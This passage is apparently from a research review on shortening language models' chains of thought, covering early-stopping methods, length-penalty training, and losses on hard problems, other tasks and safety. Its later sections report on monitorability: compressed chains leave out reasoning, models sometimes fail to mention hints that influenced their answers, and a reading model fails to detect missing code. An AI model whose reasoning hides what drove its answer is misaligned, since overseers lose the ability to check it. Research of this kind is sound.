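The effect of shortening a chain also depends on how much the chain helped in the first place. On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B solved 68.1% of the tasks with no chain, so shortening the chains could do little harm. On HumanEval Pro, it solved 71.1% without a chain, 72.0% with a quarter of its own chain, 74.2% with half, 76.2% with three-quarters and 76.8% with all of it. Half the chain kept only about half of the benefit. These figures are noisy, but they don't suggest that the second half was useless. The bug-fixing results are weak evidence either way, because accuracy was below 9% however much of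 the chain remained.

The researchers also tried cutting each chain shortly after the first complete function appeared. This removed 31% to 46% of the reasoning on programming tasks. It helped some models and harmed others, and overall was no better than cutting every chain in half. A first draft of a program may be wrong, and models spend a lot of their reasoning on checking. In a sample of chains for writing new functions, people labeled 34% of the segments as verification.

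This kind of cut saves no tokens by itself, because the model has already written the whole chain. To save tokens, software has to detect when the model can stop while it is still reasoning.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

Min and colleagues found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had already reached their final answer. Stopping at that point would save those tokens, but it isn't known during the reasoning which answer will be the final one.

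One method prompts the model for a trial answer at regular points and ends the reasoning when consecutive answers agree. Another, DEER, ends it when the model gives a trial answer with high enough confidence. Both can end the reasoning before the model corrects a mistake.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, uses a small additional model to compare each reasoning step with the one before and flag steps that add nothing new. The reasoning model gives a trial answer at a flagged step and another at the next flagged step. PUMA stops the reasoning only if the two answers match, the reasoning model's confidence in the first is above 98%, and its confidence in the second is no more than three percentage points lower. A separate rule stops long chains that keep repeating themselves, as long as the reasoning model has been at least 80% confident in one of its trial answers.

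| Method | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 58.0% | | 81.7% | |
| Stop when answers agree | 35.1% | 81.9% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Stop when confident (DEER) | 57.9% | 21.5% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

Counting the tokens used for trial answers, PUMA reduced token use by an average of 26.2% across five models. Trial answers can add many tokens. On one science benchmark, DEER made another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, use about four times as many tokens as it would have without early stopping.

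PUMA's higher accuracy is less certain than its savings. The overall figure is an average that weights every benchmark equally, and the 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes entirely from two AIME sets of 30 problems each. That model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.0 points on OlympiadBench.

Deciding whether an answer has settled is harder for programs than for numbers, because two drafts can look different but do the same thing, or differ by one character and give different results. Software could run both drafts on the same inputs and compare the outputs, as Nohara and colleagues did to group programs for voting, but this would add computing time at every check.

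### What each method needs

| Method | What it requires | Typical result in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty in training | Weights that can be changed, problems with checkable answers, and computing time for training | 25% to 65% fewer tokens, with accuracy from slightly higher to about 5 points lower |
| Stopping when the answer settles | Control over text generation and access to token probabilities | 20% to 35% fewer tokens with PUMA, with little change in accuracy |
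| Hard budget | Control over text generation | Large gains for models that overflow, and large losses if the limit is too low |
| Effort setting or reasoning switch | A model that offers one | Depends on the model and the task |
| Request for brevity | Only a prompt | Unpredictable, with large losses on hard problems |

Customers of closed models can usually use only the last two methods. Hard budgets and early stopping don't change a model's weights, but they often require running an open model, because the software has to read the chain of thought and interrupt it.

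Training is the only one of these methods that makes the model itself briefer, and it can be fairly cheap for small models. Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter model in about 20 hours on eight GPUs. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, that is $480. If the model then saves 1,200 tokens per answer, and a million tokens cost $0.20, the training pays for itself after two million answers. A large model's tokens cost more, so it saves more money per answer, but it also costs more to train.

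Researchers are also training models to reason without writing most of the steps as text. In this approach, called latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal vectors (lists of numbers) back into itself instead of turning them into words. This can cut the number of written tokens much further, but the unwritten steps still take computation, and people can't read them.

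## What is lost when chains of thought are shortened?

Many papers on shorter reasoning report no loss of accuracy, but the figure is usually an average, which can stay the same while a model gets much worse at hard problems. In the invented example below, shortening the reasoning nearly halves accuracy on the hard problems without changing the average.

| | Number of problems | Before shortening | After shortening |
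|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 95% | 97% |
| Hard | 10 | 40% | 22% |
| All | 100 | 89.5% | 89.5% |

A sound test of what is lost measures accuracy at each level of difficulty, samples several answers per problem, and includes tasks unlike the training data. It also compares the model with shortened chains of thought to the original, using the same number of tokens for both.

### Accuracy on hard problems

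Lorup shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-9B by fine-tuning it for two rounds, mostly on its own shortest correct answers. On 8,983 problems kept out of training, the resulting model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens and got 82.0% right, compared with 82.2% for the original. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +0.4 points, which rules out a large average loss.

That comparison capped chains at 32,000 tokens. The cap interrupted the original model on 544 problems and Concise-9B on 151. When Lorup let the interrupted chains continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 problems in the hard set than the original did (95% confidence interval 1 to 49 fewer). Competition mathematics accounted for 15 of the 25, a loss of about five percentage points on 279 problems. Under the cap, Concise-9B had solved three more of these competition problems than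 the original. A token limit can therefore hide a loss, because it cuts off the long chains that solve the hardest problems.

Other papers found no loss at higher difficulty. MATH-500 sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, and in *ConPress* (2026) the accuracy of two models with shortened chains of thought stayed largely stable at every level. In *ExpThink* (2026), answers shrank by 79.8% at the easiest level and 65.4% at the hardest, while accuracy rose by 2.9 points at level 3 and 6.3 points at level 4. But MATH problems are no longer demanding for newer models. Qwen3.5-9B solved 98.2% of the hard ones in Lorup's set, so few of them were difficult enough that it might fail them with shorter reasoning.

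He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for short answers. They sorted problems by how often the model had solved them before this training. Accuracy improved on many problems that the model had solved 25% to 75% of the time and changed little on the easiest and hardest ones.

Some of that improvement may be an artifact of the sorting. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 14% chance of solving it at most twice in eight attempts. The problem is then sorted as hard, and the model will probably do better on it in the next test even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the problems with one set of answers and measuring the original model's accuracy with another.

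He and colleagues also found that the reward, which penalized the length of both correct and wrong answers, could backfire. Qwen3-4B's answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but they grew longer again later in training, mainly because the wrong answers got longer.

A model can stop solving some problems when its reasoning is shortened, even if its score on a benchmark stays the same. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) describes MATH-500 problems that a model solved only before its reasoning was shortened and others that it solved only afterwards. The change in the average score reflects only the difference in size between these two groups.

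The amount of shortening matters too. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) trained models on compressed chains and found that accuracy stayed at or above 90% of its original level over a wide range of compression, then collapsed. That is a loose standard, since it would allow a fall from 80% to 72%. Accuracy was more fragile in mathematics than in general tasks. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), stronger length penalties reduced accuracy more even for the same reduction in length, so the speed of shortening may matter as well as the final length.

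### Accuracy over several samples

A model can also lose variety without losing accuracy on single attempts. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both score 50% on single attempts, but with ten attempts per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both problems.

Most tests that sample many answers to each problem have found little or no loss from shortening. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sampled 256 answers to each AIME 2025 problem before and after shortening, and the pass@k curves almost coincided from k = 1 to 128. In *RoRecomp* (2025), single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same or improved, but pass@32 fell by 1.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Bian and colleagues' shortened model scored 64.5%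 on single attempts, compared with 60.8% for the original, and its lead narrowed only beyond about 32 samples.

Lorup's results were also nearly equal on a set of 498 problems, where at least one of four answers was right for 92.0% of problems after shortening and 91.9% before. But on the hard set, extra samples didn't make up for the loss. With two to four long chains per problem, combined by voting, Concise-9B still solved 20 fewer problems than the original (95% confidence interval 1 to 39 fewer). This fits the finding by Nohara and colleagues that longer reasoning can improve the most common answer even when it doesn't improve individual answers.

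### Tasks unlike the training data

Models trained to shorten their reasoning on mathematics may do worse on other tasks. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison method that used DPO to make the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model favor its shortest correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500, and from 31.3% to 17.0% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The loss isn't inevitable, since the same method left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's programming score unchanged, and the paper's own method raised the larger model's score to 35.0%.

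In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) shortened the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b by training it on science questions. Its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3% on similar questions, and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME competition mathematics problems. The 19-point loss on AIME is large, though the paper calls the effect on performance slight.

Anwar and colleagues took their length penalty from *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), which reports much better results. There, training on mathematics alone also shortened answers to many other kinds of task, often with no loss. The training schedule may explain the difference. For one model in that paper, the first round had 150 steps of training for accuracy, then 15 steps of compression, then 145 more steps of training for accuracy. Anwar and colleagues used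 200 steps of compression with no accuracy training afterwards, because they wanted a model with degraded reasoning to repair.

Stable accuracy on a new task is informative only if the reasoning on that task also became shorter. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that accuracy held steady on programming and science after training on mathematics, but the chains of thought for those tasks hardly shrank.

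Shortening chains of thought can also cause losses outside ordinary problem-solving. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with shortened chains of thought on harmful requests, questions that the supplied text couldn't answer, and general questions in 29 languages. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a requested length, and TokenSkip leaves out less important tokens.

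| Version | Safe responses to harmful requests | Unanswerable questions recognized | Accuracy in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' DPO | 65.0% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

With 400 harmful requests, only L1's ten-point drop is clearly larger than chance variation. The effects also differed between models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 hardly affected safety but reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model recognized from 51.0% to 34.6%. Zeng and colleagues did not include a version given the same amount of training without pressure on length, so the training itself may have caused some of these changes.

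Replacing written steps with internal vectors can do more damage. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested CoLaR, a latent reasoning method, on a small Llama model trained for school mathematics. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.1% to 25.4%, about the 25% expected from guessing. A method that kept many of the steps as text scored 42.3%.

### Comparison at equal length

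A shortened model may simply stop earlier, which a token limit could achieve just as well. To check this, Lorup looked at what the original model would have answered on each hard problem if it had stopped at the same length as Concise-9B. The original was right on 866 problems at that length, compared with 930 for Concise-9B and 934 for the original at its own full length.

Part of this 64-problem lead comes from the method, because forced answers are less accurate than answers at a chain's natural end. Lorup used further chains from the original model to correct for this, which reduced the lead to 45 problems (95% confidence interval 17 to 73). Concise-9B had therefore learned to reach some answers sooner.

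Most of Concise-9B's savings, though, came from less checking. Lorup found the point in each chain after which the model, whenever it was forced to answer, gave the same answer as it did at the end. In the original model, 54% of the thinking on hard problems came after that point. Cuts to this later thinking accounted for 86% of the tokens that Concise-9B saved across the hard set and a broader one.

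### Fewer tokens but more steps

Token counts don't show whether the reasoning has become simpler. Pan and colleagues use the term pseudo-conciseness for chains that have fewer tokens but break the work into more, smaller steps. In their example, one answer to the sum 147 + 264 + 189 + 200 has 242 tokens in 13 short steps, such as "511 + 80 = 591". Another has 348 tokens in six longer steps.

When many correct answers were sampled for each problem in the training set, the answer with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 33.95% of the problems. Training a model to favor the fewest tokens can therefore increase the number of steps. On AIME 2024, the DPO method that did badly on LiveCodeBench cut the average correct answer from 7,346 to 6,144 tokens but raised the number of steps from 253 to 306. The average step shrank from 29 tokens to 20.

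The extra steps may not always be real. Pan and colleagues counted a new step at every blank line, so formatting alone can change the count. They also left wrong answers out of most averages. On MATH-500, the number of steps in correct answers rose from 111 to 124, but across all answers it fell from 146 to 138.

Fewer steps aren't always better either. The six-step answer to the sum is longer partly because it checks its result twice, and a reader may find 13 simple steps easier to follow. But counting both tokens and steps makes it harder for a method to look efficient just by using terser sentences.

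ChainPrune, Pan and colleagues' own method, trains models on chains with few tokens and few steps. It reduced tokens by 28.1% and steps by 26.8% on average without lowering accuracy. It also cut the number of faulty steps on MATH-500 by 57.8%, according to assessments by other language models. But the total number of steps on that benchmark halved, so the share of faulty steps fell by only about 15%.

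### What a reader can still learn from the reasoning

Developers also read chains of thought, or have another model read them, to see how a model reached its answer and whether it is doing something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how well a chain of thought lets a reader do this. A chain can be long enough to produce the right answer and still leave out what the reader needs.

Anwar and colleagues had a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person can follow it). They defined monitorability as the geometric mean of the two scores, so a chain that scored 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility had a monitorability of 3.46.

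After 200 steps of compression, gpt-oss-120b's average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. (Other tables in the paper imply that the science scores were about 0.2 lower both before and after compression, but fell by about the same amount.) In one physics answer, the shortened chain mentioned that an electron could pass through several intermediate states, but covered only one of them.

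Anwar and colleagues reversed much of this loss by further training the model with shortened chains. They rewarded chains that made its answer easier to predict than other chains for the same question did. On science questions, this recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. Accuracy on AIME rose from 58.8% to 64.2% but stayed below the original 77.9%.

Shorter reasoning can also be easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with different limits on answer length. Higher limits made the model's reasoning harder to monitor in most subjects, perhaps because it became more diffuse.

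What shortening appears to lose depends partly on the measure. One measure in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) is 1 divided by the number of tokens, so any shortening improves the score. A more demanding test in the same paper checks whether a weaker model can continue successfully from part of a chain.

Researchers use a separate test for whether the chain reveals what influenced the answer, since these scores don't measure that directly. They add a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to a multiple-choice question. When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its chain mentions the hint. Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made models less likely to mention it.

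Two researchers later rescored the same models with a stricter definition and found that stronger penalties made the reasoning more revealing, not less. They counted a chain as revealing only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. Saying "the professor thinks it's A, but I should work it out myself" and then choosing A didn't count. They got the same result when they trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with Arora and Zanette's reward. The rates also depended heavily on where in the question the hint appeared, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

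Their length-trained Qwen3-4B also took more shortcuts. When it counted the spelling mistakes in a long text, its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, partly because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. A version with a stronger penalty made the necessary changes when reorganizing a program, but sometimes left out existing code that it should have copied. Another model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect that code would be missing.

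### The running cost of programs

Shortening chains of thought could also make a model's programs slower. In mathematics, further thinking that doesn't change the answer serves at most to check it. But a programming problem has many correct solutions with different running times, so a model may find a slow program that works and then use more tokens to find a faster one. A reward based only on correctness and length penalizes those extra tokens.

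Suppose a model solves two-sum with nested loops after 1,000 tokens and with a hash table after 3,000. If both programs pass the tests, Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.2 is 0.946 for the nested loops and 0.854 for the hash table, so training favors the slower program. If a large test input makes the nested loops time out, their reward is zero and training favors the hash table.

Shortening chains of thought could also lead to faster code. Because the hash table is a standard solution, a model may write it immediately but need a long chain to get an unusual, slower method to work. Code speed and chain length can change independently, too. When Chambon and colleagues trained models to write faster programs, the chains of thought stayed about the same length.

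The programming results from studies of shorter reasoning don't show whether it makes code less efficient, because they measure correctness. Pan and colleagues report only the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved. *SEER* (2025) asked models for concise reasoning on HumanEval and MBPP and compared length and accuracy. The changes in both varied widely between models. Lorup's set includes 335 code tasks, and average reasoning length on them fell from 5,800 to 3,800 tokens. Both models solved all of them, so the tasks were too easy to reveal even a loss of correctness.

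The missing measurement is the efficiency of one model's programs before and after length training. A third copy of the model, trained for just as long without a length penalty, would separate the effect of shorter reasoning from the effect of the training itself. The comparison would need many problems and the same precautions as a test of reasoning effort levels. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of running times on 141 problems had a margin of error of about 10%, so detecting a 5% slowdown would take roughly four times as many problems.
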